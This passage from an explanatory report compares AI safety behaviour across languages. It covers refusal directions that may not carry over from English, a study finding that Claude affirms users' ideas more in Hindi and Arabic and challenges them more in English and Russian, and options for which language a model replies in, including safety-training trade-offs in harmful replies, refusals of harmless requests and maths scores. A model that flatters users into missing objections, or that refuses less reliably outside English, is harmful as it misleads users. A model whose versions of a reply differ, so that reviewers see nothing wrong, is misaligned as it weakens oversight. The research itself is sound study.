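The real shares were below 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama (about 27%), and some were negative. This fits the idea that a model can represent a harmful meaning without triggering the refusal it learned in English. But Oppong and colleagues didn't generate any replies, so the models might still refuse through some other mechanism. Earlier research they cite found that the direction carried over between languages in which models had received safety training.

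### Warmer in Hindi, stricter in Russian

Two replies can be harmless and still give different advice. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) examines which values Claude expresses in its 20 most common languages. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in which users asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. Claude labelled each conversation for 339 values, and a statistical method combined values that often occur together into four scales. The comparison accounts for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

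Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often affirmed people's ideas and used humor. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Anthropic gives the example of a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask for feedback on the same business plan and might come away with different opinions of how good it is.

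Differences in how Claude replies across languages could matter for safety if a user's plan is dangerous and they need to hear an objection. But Anthropic didn't measure how these differences affected users, and the four scales it used capture only 15% of the variation in values. Claude also did the labelling, so part of the difference could come from how it judges warmth in each language. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences, though uneven training data is one possibility. It also hasn't decided how much variation is desirable, since what sounds encouraging in one language may sound insincere in another.

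### The user's language, English or both

Answering everyone in English is the hardest option to justify. It suits English-speaking reviewers but not users who can't read English, and there is little evidence that it makes replies safer. The low attack success of gpt-oss-20b may come from thorough refusal training rather than the English sentence it uses.

The user's language is the better default for a model that has passed safety tests in that language. If a model hasn't passed them, more safety training can help. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on their multilingual data, harmful replies fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. Results improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. However, the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

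A weak model may also write the user's language too badly for its answers to be useful. On ordinary tasks, an AI judge gave Llama 3.1 8B's Latvian 1.7 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.2 for its English. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that translating the task into English and the answer back improved fluency and correctness in languages like Latvian, though the 70B model gained little. The researchers tested only harmless tasks, so the effect on safety is unknown.

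If the model gave every reply in both languages, the user and an English-speaking reviewer could read the same exchange. None of these studies tests this approach. Replies would be roughly twice as long, and the two versions might not match. If the model left a warning out of the Thai version but kept it in the English one, the reviewer would see nothing wrong.

Showing refusals in both languages seems worth the extra line. The model or a filter would decide whether to refuse, and the software would then show a prepared translation, as with the emergency messages described above. The model wouldn't have to write in a language it handles badly, and the change would take little work for gpt-oss-20b, which already refuses with the same sentence almost every time. However, most refusals in the joint exercise explained the reason or suggested an alternative, which a fixed sentence can't do. For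 a request about self-harm, the message would also need to tell the person where to get help.
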